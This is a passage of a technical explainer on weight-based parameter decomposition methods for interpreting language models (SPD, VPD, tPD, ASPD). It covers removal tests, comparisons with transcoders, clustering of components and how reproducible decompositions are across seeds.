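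Bushnaq and colleagues also made a smaller fix to SPD's masks, which could fall slightly below zero. They found that these negative values had caused most of the spurious splitting in SPD's toy models when the importance penalty was too high, so part of SPD's apparent sensitivity to that penalty came from the faulty masks.

### A lookup table that passes the weaker test

The test of removals is this strict in order to rule out a decomposition that one could invent without looking inside the network. It is like the earlier example of the 50 specialist networks, but with one component for every datapoint instead of every task. Each datapoint $x$ in the training set gets a made-up component $\theta_x$ that produces the right output on $x$ by itself and is declared important only there. As before, one last component, declared never important, makes the components sum to the network's parameters.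 The result is a table of memorised answers, which doesn't explain how the network works and fails on new inputs.

For example, a network with a single weight of 2 doubles its input. With three datapoints, the made-up components for the datapoints must each be 2, and the last component must be $2-6=-4$ so that all four sum to the original weight. On an input of 1, the component for that input gives the correct output, 2. The output becomes 4 if the component for another datapoint is also kept, or $-2$ if the $-4$ component is kept instead of that one. These other components were supposed to be unneeded on this input, so removing only some of them should have made no difference. A test that always removes them together would never detect the problem.

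Being able to remove components in any combination also lets us combine explanations. If one set of components accounts for the output on $x_1$ and another for the output on $x_2$, the two sets together should give the right output on both. But in the one-weight network, combining the components for two datapoints doubles the output on each.

But an unrestricted search would be too strict. When a network holds many circuits in superposition, the idle ones still add a little noise. Suppose 100 idle circuits each add either $0.01$ or $-0.01$ at random. Their total is typically about $\pm 0.1$. A search could remove every negative contribution and keep the 50 or so positive ones, raising the total to about 0.5 and making circuits the network barely uses look important. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the search use the same $r$ for a given piece on every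 input in a batch. A choice that exploits the noise on one input is unlikely to work on the others, so the search has to rely on faults that recur.

### Results on a 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model on part of the Pile, a large text collection, and decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices. They left out the matrices that convert tokens into vectors and back. VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents and finished with 9,972 alive, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. At a typical position in a text, 205 of these had any importance, or eight to nine per matrix. The matrices have ranks of up to 768, so this is a large simplification if those 205 subcomponents really carry out the model's computation at that position.

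To check, they ran the model with only various selections of the pieces, always without the remainders. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The last column shows what share of its original training the target network had completed when it predicted equally well.

| What remains in place | Cross-entropy | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Target network | 2.71 | 100% |
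| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Pieces under random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Pieces with importance above 0, at full strength | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each piece scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Pieces with importance above 0.5, at full strength | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A cross-entropy of 2.71 corresponds to choosing among about 15 equally likely tokens, 2.84 to about 17, and 2.99 to about 20. That loss seems modest for so few pieces, but larger when compared with the network's progress during training, shown in the last column. Language models improve quickly at first and slowly afterwards, and the target network had already reached 2.99 after less than a tenth of its training. By this measure, the important pieces don't capture most of what the rest of the training added.

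Random masks leave each unneeded piece at half strength on average. The table shows that removing these pieces entirely raises cross-entropy from 2.84 to 2.94, so together they must do some useful computation. Bushnaq and colleagues could have improved the scores in the lower rows by training on those exact removals, but they chose not to because that could bring the scores close to perfect without the pieces capturing any more of the network.

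Adversarial masks expose a much larger gap:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the target network |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that had learned nothing and gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most 10.8. By 160 steps, the masked network does far worse than this because it confidently predicts the wrong tokens. The search caused this only by weakening pieces within the limits forecast to be safe.

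Bushnaq and colleagues point out that complete robustness would not be desirable, because idle circuits produce noise. This is only a partial defence here, because they had already made the search share its $r$ values across a batch of 128 texts to guard against exploiting noise. They also suspect that much greater robustness is achievable, and describe their search method as relatively primitive.

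The choice of masks can greatly change an explanation. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">" with probability 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for a small set of pieces that would still produce this prediction. When they scaled the pieces by their importances and switched off the rest, 14 were enough. The same 14 failed completely when adversarial masks left some of the other pieces partly in place. For the shorter text "< u", a search that used adversarial masks from the start kept 162 pieces. The 14 did contribute to the prediction, since deleting just two of them from the full network cut the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.046. But they were only a small part of the computation, and someone who used the weaker test could have mistaken them for all of it.

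They also edited the model by hand. Several pieces in the third layer respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced one piece's write vector so that, when the piece responds, its output pushes the model towards the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. For comparison, they fine-tuned the model for the same task with LoRA, a standard technique that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. With 947 training examples, LoRA gave a better trade-off than the manual edit between making the change and preserving behaviour on other text. With only 10, LoRA did better than the manual edit on nearby text but worse on text in general. They call their example cherry-picked, so it doesn't show that such edits usually work.

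### The comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with two kinds of transcoder, replacing all four MLP layers at once. One kind has a separate transcoder for each layer, while the other, the cross-layer transcoder, has units that can write to several layers. It isn't obvious how to count active units fairly, because a VPD piece belongs to one matrix and each MLP layer has two. So they counted in three ways: units per matrix or transcoder, units needed to rebuild one MLP layer's output, and total active parameters. On all three counts, VPD gave better predictions than the transcoders at the same sparsity.

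However, VPD trains on the model's final output, which this comparison also measures, while the transcoders had trained to reproduce the activations at each layer. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained and evaluated the methods on a range of matched objectives, VPD's lead disappeared. The original lead therefore seems to come more from the training objective than from splitting the weights. VPD did keep one advantage because, unlike the transcoders, it did not overfit to its training objective.

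VPD's pieces also weren't clearly easier to interpret than transcoders' units. In a test called intruder detection, a language model sees several examples on which a unit is active and one on which it is not, and has to pick out the odd one. When small importances were ignored, VPD's pieces scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than transcoders trained on the final output. The case for VPD over transcoders therefore depends on its direct connection to the weights and on the removal test, which also discourages feature splitting, rather than on better predictions or clearer meanings.

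### Decomposing only part of a model

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) save computation by decomposing a network only partially. Their method, tPD, looks only for the pieces that the network needs to process a chosen set of inputs.

Running VPD on only those inputs would not fully determine the pieces. The earlier matrix doubles the first coordinate and copies the second. Suppose every chosen input has a second coordinate of 0, like $(3,0)$. A piece with write vector $(2,0)$ and read vector $(1,k)$ gives the correct output $(6,0)$ for any $k$, but on the input $(0,4)$ it outputs $(8k,0)$. Deleting the piece could therefore change the outputs for other inputs by any amount.

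tPD trains on both the chosen inputs and general text, and gives each matrix a remainder that can have any rank. On the chosen inputs, an adversarial search can remove any fraction of the remainder, so the sparse pieces have to reproduce the output without it. On general text, the remainder stays fully in place. The importance penalty applies only to the sparse pieces, on both kinds of text. Training therefore moves whatever isn't needed for the chosen inputs into the remainder, and shapes the pieces to interfere as little as possible with everything else.

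On the toy network that computes 100 functions, Vigouroux and Sharkey chose three functions and recovered exactly three pieces in the input matrix, in about 500 training steps compared with 2,500 for the full decomposition. For the four-layer model from the VPD study, they chose CSS, the code that controls how web pages look. tPD returned 1,638 pieces using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model made only of these pieces behaved much like the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but broke down on everything else, mostly predicting "the" on English text.

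They could not remove the model's knowledge of CSS by deleting all 1,638 pieces, because many of them are also active elsewhere. But some pieces were very specific. One was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, and deleting pieces of this kind made the model worse at CSS without changing its performance on other languages.

The most convincing experiment used a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. The model had memorised two common Python phrases, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". tPD found 248 pieces for the two phrases. Repeated runs on the smaller model had given broadly similar pieces. Vigouroux and Sharkey suppressed either completion, with almost no effect on other text, by deleting the pieces specific to that phrase. When they decomposed the model on only the two phrases and without remainders, each deletion had heavy side effects.

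They then chose two pairs of pieces in the same layer, adjusted the strengths of their write vectors, and swapped those vectors within each pair. The model now completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions elsewhere barely changed. This is better evidence than a deletion, because tPD never trains on swaps. If the read and write vectors had been an arbitrary way of dividing up the weights, we would have little reason to expect the swap to work. They say these were the only pairs they tried, so they did not pick a success out of many failures.

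Short memorised phrases are an easy case, as Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge, and general knowledge would probably be harder to edit. Vigouroux and Sharkey also raise the problem of redundancy. If a network has two mechanisms for the same task, the sparse pieces may capture only one and leave the other in the remainder. The pieces would then explain the output but not everything the network does to produce it. Because the pieces describe only the activations that the chosen inputs produce, they are also not exactly the same as the pieces a full decomposition would find.

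### Larger models, fewer guarantees

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, reached much larger models by changing what the pieces have to achieve. Their method, ASPD (activation-supported parameter decomposition), still uses rank-one pieces $u_cv_c^\top$ and switches on only a few at a time. It estimates the output of a weight matrix $W$ as

$$\hat y=\sum_c g_c\,(v_c^\top x)\,u_c$$

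and trains the pieces to bring $\hat y$ close to $Wx$, the matrix's true output. VPD compares the final predictions of the whole model, so its training signal has to travel back through all the later layers. ASPD's signal comes from the matrix itself.

In ASPD, each $g_c$ is either 0 or 1, set by a sparse autoencoder that trains alongside the pieces. Piece $c$ switches on when the autoencoder's feature $c$ is active in the residual stream, which links every piece to a feature that it reads or writes. The loss combines the error in $\hat y$ with the autoencoder's reconstruction error, and a fixed limit keeps the average number of active pieces at 32.

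ASPD keeps the rank-one form and the sparsity but drops both faithfulness requirements. It has no loss that makes the pieces add up to the original weights or makes the unneeded ones removable in any combination. The pieces only have to reproduce the matrix's output on typical text when the right ones are switched on. The objective therefore does not rule out the lookup table, and the only obstacle to it is the limited number of pieces. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their scheme, so the objection that transcoders need not describe the actual weights also applies to ASPD.

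They tested it on one matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2b and Qwen-3-8b, the last two being language models from Google and Alibaba with roughly 2 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-2 small is the only one that they decomposed as a whole, into 442,368 pieces. These are their intruder-detection scores, where guessing would score 0.20:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2b | Qwen-3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
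| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder, treated as a parameter decomposition | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, ignoring importances below 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

VPD scored close to chance on both larger models. It did no better when Cao and colleagues deleted the pieces most closely linked to a chosen feature and measured how well the effect was confined to that feature. In Qwen-3-8b, ASPD's deletions were 6.7 times as well targeted as random deletions, compared with 0.9 times for VPD's.

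This is a useful test from outside the group that developed VPD, but it may not show VPD at its best. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the importance penalty and learning rates usually need extensive tuning for each new model, but Cao and colleagues used the same settings for all three models. They also gave VPD 24,576 pieces for the GPT-2 matrix, eight times as many as Bushnaq and colleagues used for a matrix of the same size, although the advice was to stay within about twice the number needed. A variant that adjusted the penalty automatically did no better, so poor tuning may not fully explain the result. VPD may scale badly, but these runs show only that it failed under these conditions.

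Cao and colleagues also tried restoring the requirements they had dropped. Adding random removals to the transcoder's training lowered its score from 0.54 to 0.18 on GPT-2 and from 0.60 to 0.22 on Qwen. Real networks may not divide into pieces that are both easy to interpret and freely removable, or the removal loss may not suit a transcoder's design. They say adapting it properly would take more work. They still think the loss provides important properties, including protection against feature splitting, but they are unsure whether such modular pieces can be obtained.

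Pieces without these guarantees can still be useful. Cao and colleagues looked in GPT-2 for a circuit, mapped by earlier researchers, that completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found pieces that matched several of its known steps, such as detecting a repeated name. Deleting one pair of pieces from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern that helps the model avoid answering "John". This shows that these directions matter to the circuit, but not that they belong to a set of parts that make up the matrix.

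### Taking the pieces to be real parts

In a footnote to *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc*, a blog post about SPD, guydar doubts that requiring the pieces to add up to the original weights is a strong constraint on its own. VPD's parameter counts support this doubt. A typical MLP matrix in the four-layer model has about 2.4 million entries, while VPD's pieces for it contain 11.8 million adjustable numbers, so the sum could fix at most about a fifth of them. The remainder term also makes the total exact whatever the pieces are.

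Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the removal tests. If deleting a piece changes the output in a specific and predictable way, the network uses something along that direction. It is harder to show that a network does not use a piece on a given input, because the pieces VPD marks as unneeded still improve the network's predictions when they stay partly in place, and the wrong selection of them can ruin the output. So if a piece appears important in one network and absent from another, the second network may still carry out the same computation, spread thinly over pieces that VPD marked as unimportant.

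Bushnaq and colleagues have not settled how much robustness is enough, but they suggest considering which removals someone would realistically make, and on which inputs. The numpy and pandas pieces do well by that standard, because Vigouroux and Sharkey made the deletions they cared about and measured the side effects. The claim that all 9,972 pieces are the network's real parts covers every combination of removals, and the results at 160 and 320 steps are direct evidence against it. A claim that two networks share one particular piece is narrower, and one could test it by, for example, deleting the piece from each network and comparing which outputs change.

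## What should count as one component?

We can delete the same piece from two networks only if we know where a piece begins and ends. The smallest candidate is the subcomponent, a single rank-one matrix. A cluster is the sum of a group of subcomponents that tend to matter on the same inputs. A circuit is a set of pieces that pass information to one another, often across several layers, to produce some behaviour. Two networks can match on one of these units but not another.

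### Two splits of the identity matrix

On a plane, the identity matrix is the sum of two pieces that lie along the axes, and equally the sum of two pieces turned by 45 degrees:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

To get the cosine between two matrices, we multiply their matching entries, add up the products and divide by both lengths. All four pieces here have length 1, and every axis piece has a cosine of 0.5 with every turned piece. So the best match between the two splits is 0.5, although the whole matrices are identical and have a cosine of 1. The best match can be even lower in more dimensions, falling as low as 1/16 for a 16-dimensional identity matrix. The identity is only an example, since any block of rank two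 or more splits into rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways.

Sparse use can remove this freedom, as it did for the matrix that doubles one coordinate. Suppose a share $s$ of the inputs use both axes, like $(3,4)$, and the rest use only one. The axis split then needs an average of $1+s$ pieces per input, while the turned split always needs two. The importance penalty therefore favours the axis split by $1-s$ pieces, which is only a tenth of a piece when 90% of inputs use both axes. When all inputs use both, the penalty favours neither split, as with the identity matrix that SPD recovered in its toy networks.

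Some freedom also remains if one piece never matters without the other. Suppose the inputs look like $(3,0)$ or $(3,4)$, but never like $(0,4)$. This split is then as sparse as the axis split:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

In the new split, only the first piece has any effect on $(3,0)$, and the network needs both pieces on $(3,4)$. But each piece has a cosine of only 0.71 with its counterpart in the axis split. An input like $(0,4)$ would distinguish the two splits, because the new split needs both pieces there and the axis split needs only one. So requiring sparse use fully determines a pair of pieces like this only if each sometimes matters without the other.

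Language models may often fail this condition. A reader commenting on the Alignment Forum post that announced VPD suggested that the most important circuits are probably useful on many tokens, and doubted that a method built on sparsity could isolate them. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed in that work does contain pieces that matter on many tokens. One subcomponent of a query matrix matters on 96.7% of tokens, so the other subcomponents of that matrix seldom matter without it.

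The number of pieces is better determined than their directions. The removal test would reject a decomposition that split the plane's identity matrix into five pieces, one for each direction of the pentagon from the superposition example. If each piece could copy its own direction unaided, each feature would need one piece instead of two. But the five pieces together multiply every input by 2.5, so leaving the unneeded ones partly in place would ruin the output. Bushnaq and colleagues checked whether the number of pieces was stable in their language model by giving VPD half, one, two and four times the usual number of subcomponents. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 of them were active at least once per million tokens. This is good evidence against endless splitting, but the pieces themselves could have differed between runs.

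### Grouping pieces that matter together

The two pieces of either split add up to the same matrix, which is the main reason to compare clusters instead of single pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues left the grouping for later when they introduced SPD. The VPD report includes an explicit grouping method, based on the principle that the best grouping allows the shortest description of which parts the network used.

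The method first turns each importance into on or off, with anything above 0.01 counting as on. A group is on whenever any of its members is. If there are $k$ groups, and group $i$ contains $r_i$ subcomponents and is on at $s_i$ positions in the text, the cost of the grouping is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{MDL}}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\,(\log_2 k+\alpha\,r_i).$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to name the groups that are on. Picking out one of 1,024 groups takes 10 bits, so two pieces that always act together take fewer bits to name as one group. This argument goes back to APD. A reader of *Attribution based parameter decomposition*, a LessWrong post about that method, objected that the argument gives no reason to penalize a component's rank. The VPD version has a separate justification for the rank penalty. Anyone studying a single input has to inspect every matrix in the groups that are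 on, and $\alpha$ sets how much that effort counts. Without this penalty, the grouping with the lowest total would put the whole network in one group.

If two subcomponents are each on at 100 positions and their co-activation is 0.5, they are on together at 50 positions, and a merged group would be on at 150. If their co-activation is 0.9, they are on together at 90, and the merged group would be on at 110.

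| Co-activation | Cost if separate | Cost if merged | Merge when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2{,}000+200\alpha$ | $1{,}500+300\alpha$ | $\alpha<5$ |
| 0.9 | $2{,}000+200\alpha$ | $1{,}100+220\alpha$ | $\alpha<45$ |

For two subcomponents that are on equally often and have co-activation $c$, the general rule is

$$\alpha<\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}.$$

The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges groups to minimize an objective. At each step it ranks all possible merges by their effect on the objective and picks one at random, strongly favoring those that give the lowest value. It continues until one group is left, then goes back to the point where merging stopped lowering the objective. The random choices help it avoid getting stuck with a poor early merge, but they also mean that two clusterings of the same subcomponents can differ. A comparison of clusters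 therefore has a third source of randomness, besides the training seed and the decomposition seed.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune $\alpha$ carefully, because most subcomponents were interpretable without clustering and they rarely used the clusters. A comparison between networks would need to choose $\alpha$ more carefully, because the same value would produce looser clusters in a larger network. At $\alpha=5$, pairs merge when their co-activation is above one half in a network with 1,024 groups, but above one third in a network with about a million groups.

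The simple rule also ignores a small saving that can matter a lot for rare subcomponents. Each merge leaves one fewer group, so every name gets slightly shorter. With 1,024 groups that are each on 100 times on average, this saves about 144 bits in total. Merging two subcomponents that are on once each, and never together, otherwise adds only $2\alpha$ bits. Under the published formula, the merge therefore reduces the total for any $\alpha$ below about 72, even if the two are unrelated.

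Clustering also misses pieces that work together from different positions in the text, because it only counts co-activation at the same position. For example, an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. Its query and key pieces may never be on at the same position, so co-activation provides no basis for grouping them. Pieces that are on almost everywhere often co-activate whether or not they work together.

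The best evidence for grouping by co-activation comes from toy networks. Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* compared ten ways of grouping subcomponents on 20 decompositions of the networks that compute many functions with few neurons. A score of 1 means the groups match the known mechanisms perfectly, and 0 means they do no better than chance. Co-activation scored 0.99 when computed from the importances' actual values and 0.98 when any importance above 0.1 counted as on. With the VPD report's cut-off of 0.01, it scored 0.76, although the confidence interval for the difference from the best method reached zero. Grouping subcomponents by the similarity of their effects on the output scored about 0.

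This write-up is informal, undated and unreviewed, and it gets VPD's name wrong. The scores also depend on knowing the correct number of groups, which would be unknown in a language model. On 27 other decompositions with planted groups, co-activation did no better than chance. On the 67-million-parameter model, where the correct groups are unknown, Mayner found that co-activation clusters preserved the model's predictions better than the alternatives when only some of the clusters were kept.

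Grouping by co-activation has also worked for other units. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* groups sparse autoencoder features that activate together on questions about countries. Amplifying a group for a country together with a group for a relation changed the model's answers to fit both. The groups are therefore useful for controlling the model's behaviour, but they are not parts of its weights. For parameter components, Bushnaq and colleagues found that clusters agreed only slightly better across repeated decompositions than single subcomponents did.

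### One piece, several mechanisms

A single subcomponent can also be too broad to count as one component. VPD's frequency penalty was prompted by subcomponents that had two roles, with the sign of the inner activation determining which role they performed. That sign is arbitrary, since flipping the signs of both $U$ and $V$ leaves the matrix unchanged. Comparing such subcomponents across networks would therefore require allowing the positive role in one network to correspond to the negative role in the other.

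Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical toy case in which this goes much further. A network with layers only 21 neurons wide holds 64 rank-one circuits, of which only one is ever active at a time. The circuits fall into groups of eight that share the same source or target neurons. If eight circuits all write along the same vector $U$, their sum is

$$UV_1^\top+\dots+UV_8^\top=U(V_1+\dots+V_8)^\top,$$

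which is again a rank-one matrix. As with the two-role pieces, the importance penalty gives training no reason to separate them, so the 64 circuits can collapse into eight pieces.

Suppose one network's decomposition separates the eight circuits and another's combines them into one piece. If the eight read vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the combined piece has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt8 \approx 0.35$ with each of the eight single ones. The two networks could contain exactly the same circuits and still appear to match poorly. Clustering the second network's pieces would not help, because clustering can only merge pieces, and the combined piece needs to be split.

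The frequency penalty was meant to prevent this, but it does not seem to have removed every such piece. In the final decomposition, one MLP piece is active on female names and text about women, but also in various other contexts, many of them apparently scientific. Bushnaq and colleagues describe it as apparently polysemantic. It could be one mechanism that people can't make sense of, or several that VPD failed to separate.

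### A mechanism spread over attention heads

Researchers often compare attention layers one head at a time. Many language models have a "previous-token head", which attends mainly to the preceding token. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the clearest example is head 1 in layer 1 (the second of four layers), which puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. But other heads in that layer also attend to recent tokens.

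VPD traced this behaviour to two subcomponents, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, labelled q:316 and k:329. To see how two pieces can act in several heads, consider the score that decides how much head $h$ attends from position $t$ to position $t'$:

$$\text{score}_h(t,t')=\sum_{c,c'}(V_{Q,c}^\top x_t)\,\big((U_{Q,c}^{h})^\top R_\tau\,U_{K,c'}^{h}\big)\,(V_{K,c'}^\top x_{t'})$$

Here $x_t$ and $x_{t'}$ are the activations at the two positions, and $R_\tau$ is a rotation that depends on the distance $\tau$ between them. The read vectors $V$ are the same for every head. Each write vector $U$ has 768 numbers, divided into six slices of 128, one per head. A pair of pieces therefore contributes to the scores of all six heads, and its contribution to each head depends on how well the two slices for that head align at that distance.

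The slices of q:316 and k:329 line up best at short distances in several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues deleted q:316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Deleting any other query piece had no distinguishable effect. Both the alignment and the deletion results are therefore evidence that this is one mechanism spread over several heads.

A head-by-head comparison could easily miss the previous-token mechanism in a second network. If that network spread the mechanism over 12 heads, none of them might look like head 1, and a researcher could conclude that the mechanism was absent. Even two networks with the same number of heads could divide the mechanism differently among them. Comparing the query and key pieces across the whole layer would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't show what the heads do with the tokens they attend to. In this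 model, the heads seem to carry forward largely different information from those tokens.

The query piece q:316 also has a second partner, the key piece k:119, which responds mainly to punctuation, brackets and newlines and matters on 16% of tokens. Together, they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, often further back than the previous token. Two circuits can share a piece, but clustering assigns each subcomponent to exactly one group, so it can't represent q:316 as a member of both mechanisms.

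### Circuits as the unit

A circuit comes closest to what people usually mean by an algorithm, but its boundaries depend on the chosen behaviour and test. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues used adversarial masks to narrow the pieces responsible for this prediction to 150. They found 160 for the prediction "his" after "The prince lost". Only 95 of the first 150 appeared at the same position in the second circuit, although both circuits are in the same network and do almost the same task. An overlap of about 63% between circuits from two networks would therefore be hard to interpret without knowing how much circuits vary within each network.

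As with the closing bracket, a weaker test gives a much smaller circuit. With everything else switched off, six pieces were enough to predict "her" with probability 0.895, but under adversarial masks the probability fell below 0.0005. Four of the six carry the information that the princess is female to "lost", and the other two detect the verb and favour a pronoun. Two networks could well share the six-piece route and differ in most of the other pieces. Vigouroux and Sharkey choose the inputs before the decomposition begins, so the circuit's scope is explicit, but the result still depends on that choice.

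The right unit depends on the claim. If the claim is that two networks share one narrow operation, such as detecting a particular word, single subcomponents are a reasonable place to start, provided that each sometimes matters without the others. If several subcomponents always act together, it is better to compare their sum, because the individual pieces may be arbitrary. To test for a shared algorithm, researchers need to compare circuits, found with the same behaviour and the same removal test in both networks. They should choose the unit and the clustering settings before they look at the matches, because otherwise they could keep regrouping the pieces until something matched.

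## Does decomposing the same network twice give the same components?

Components from two networks may fail to match only because the method decomposes a network differently each time it runs. We can measure this variation by decomposing one network twice, changing only the decomposition seed. The matching score between the two runs is the reproducibility ceiling. If the ceiling is 0.5, two separately trained networks that score 0.5 may match about as closely as the method allows, even though the maximum score is 1.

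### Scoring the agreement between two runs

The usual score is the MMCS, which earlier measured how well SPD's pieces matched the known columns of a matrix. Between two runs $A$ and $B$ it is

$$\mathrm{MMCS}(A\to B)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\ \max_{b\in B}\ \cos(a,b).$$

This example compares three directions from each run. Each row is a direction from run A, each column is a direction from run B, and each entry is the cosine between the two.

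| | $(1,0,0)$ | $(0,1,0)$ | $(0,0,1)$ | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0,0)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $(0.8,0.6,0)$ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| $(0.8,-0.6,0)$ | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |

All three directions in run A have the same best match, and the score is $(1+0.8+0.8)/3\approx0.87$. The score is high even though run A found nothing like $(0,0,1)$. If we start from run B instead, the best matches have similarities of 1, 0.6 and 0, and the score falls to 0.53. The Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity, also gives 0.53 here.

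The choice seems to matter little for sparse autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose (2026) compared the two approaches in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* and found that the vast majority of units scored the same under both. Parameter components agree less well across seeds, so they could share partners more often.

### Five decompositions of one language model

Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD on their four-layer language model five times, changing only the random seed from the settings of their main decomposition. They also trained five copies each of several kinds of transcoder on the same model. The last column below gives the score for pieces that still have their random starting values.

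| What they compared | MMCS across seeds | Untrained pieces |
|---|---|---|
| VPD write vectors $U$ | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| VPD read vectors $V$ | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| VPD whole rank-one pieces | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| VPD clusters of pieces | 0.32 | – |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on each layer's activations | 0.81 | – |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on each layer's activations | 0.61 | – |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.44 | – |
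| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.35 | – |

A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so the typical vector resembles one in the other run, but not closely enough to call them the same vector.

Whole pieces score lower than their vectors because the cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosines between their parts:

$$\cos\big(UV^\top,\,U'V'^\top\big)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}U_iV_j\,U'_iV'_j}{\|U\|\|V\|\|U'\|\|V'\|}=\cos(U,U')\,\cos(V,V').$$

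Two pieces whose write vectors and read vectors each agree at 0.9 therefore score 0.81. A whole-piece score of 0.28 is what we would get if the write vectors and read vectors each agreed at 0.53, so it isn't additional evidence that the pieces disagree.

The product of the two averages is 0.25, slightly less than the measured 0.28. For untrained pieces, the measured score of 0.012 is below the product of 0.016, because the best match for a write vector and the best match for a read vector usually belong to different pieces. A score above the product suggests that agreement is uneven, with some pieces recurring in both vectors and others in neither. For example, if one pair of pieces agreed at 0.9 in both vectors and another at 0.1 in both, each vector would average 0.5 but whole pieces would average 0.41. VPD may therefore find some pieces reliably despite the low overall score. Some weight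 matrices may also give more consistent results than others.

Bushnaq and colleagues label the score for clusters "cross-model", which appears to refer to two decompositions of one network rather than to two trained networks. The score is in a column of scores across seeds, the five runs all have the same target, and they use "cross-model" elsewhere for decompositions of that target with different numbers of pieces. The 0.32 is therefore another ceiling, and does not measure whether separate networks share components.

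The score is also lower than we might have hoped. If the runs disagreed mainly because a block of rank two or more can split in many ways, adding the pieces of each block back together should have removed most of the disagreement. Clustering the components to do this raised the score by only 0.04. This is weak evidence that the blocks themselves differ, because the clustering makes random choices of its own and nobody had tuned it carefully.

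The transcoder scores suggest that consistency depends heavily on the training objective. Per-layer transcoders scored 0.81 when trained on each layer's activations, but 0.44 when trained on the model's final output, which VPD also trains on. This is probably because a unit can write in directions that have no effect on later layers or the final output. Training on the final output doesn't constrain that part of the unit's write vector, so it can vary between runs, whereas training on each layer's activations penalises deviations in every direction. Among methods that train on the final output, VPD is slightly more consistent than the transcoders.

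VPD could also train on hidden activations, but when Bushnaq and colleagues added a loss for this, the reconstruction error fell only from 0.41 to 0.33. They do not normally use this loss because a perfect reconstruction would include the noise that idle circuits produce. Repeating the five runs with this loss would show whether it makes the components more consistent across runs.

### A stable number of unstable pieces

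The number of pieces VPD finds is much more consistent. In the capacity test described earlier, that number barely changed when VPD had more pieces available. Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed roughly constant, so the larger runs did not sacrifice fit to use fewer pieces. For transcoders, the number of living units grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

Bushnaq and colleagues then checked whether larger runs split the units of smaller ones. They counted two units as a match if their output vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5. For per-layer transcoders with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 units, 57% of the units in the small run had more than one match in the large run. For the smallest and largest VPD runs, 2.7% did.

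The gap between 57% and 2.7% exaggerates VPD's advantage, because a piece with no match counts as unsplit even if the other run replaced it with something different. Many VPD pieces probably have no match above 0.5, since VPD's write vectors have an average best match of only 0.48 even between runs of the same size. A fairer comparison would include only the pieces with at least one match and count how many have several. The steady count of living pieces is better evidence against feature splitting, because it does not depend on matching.

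### Better agreement on two short prompts

Vigouroux and Sharkey tested tPD's consistency by running it with two seeds on the same four-layer model, with "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" as the chosen inputs. They paired each piece with the piece from the other run whose whole matrix was most similar. They describe the agreement between the paired pieces' vectors as strong, especially for the read vectors.

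The write vectors of the query and key matrices agreed less well. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, and rotating both by the same matrix $R$ leaves it unchanged, since $(Rq)^\top(Rk)=q^\top k$. The pieces of both matrices can therefore drift together without affecting the output. Adversarial removals should prevent this, because they pair pieces of one matrix with the original version of the other, but Vigouroux and Sharkey still consistently saw some drift.

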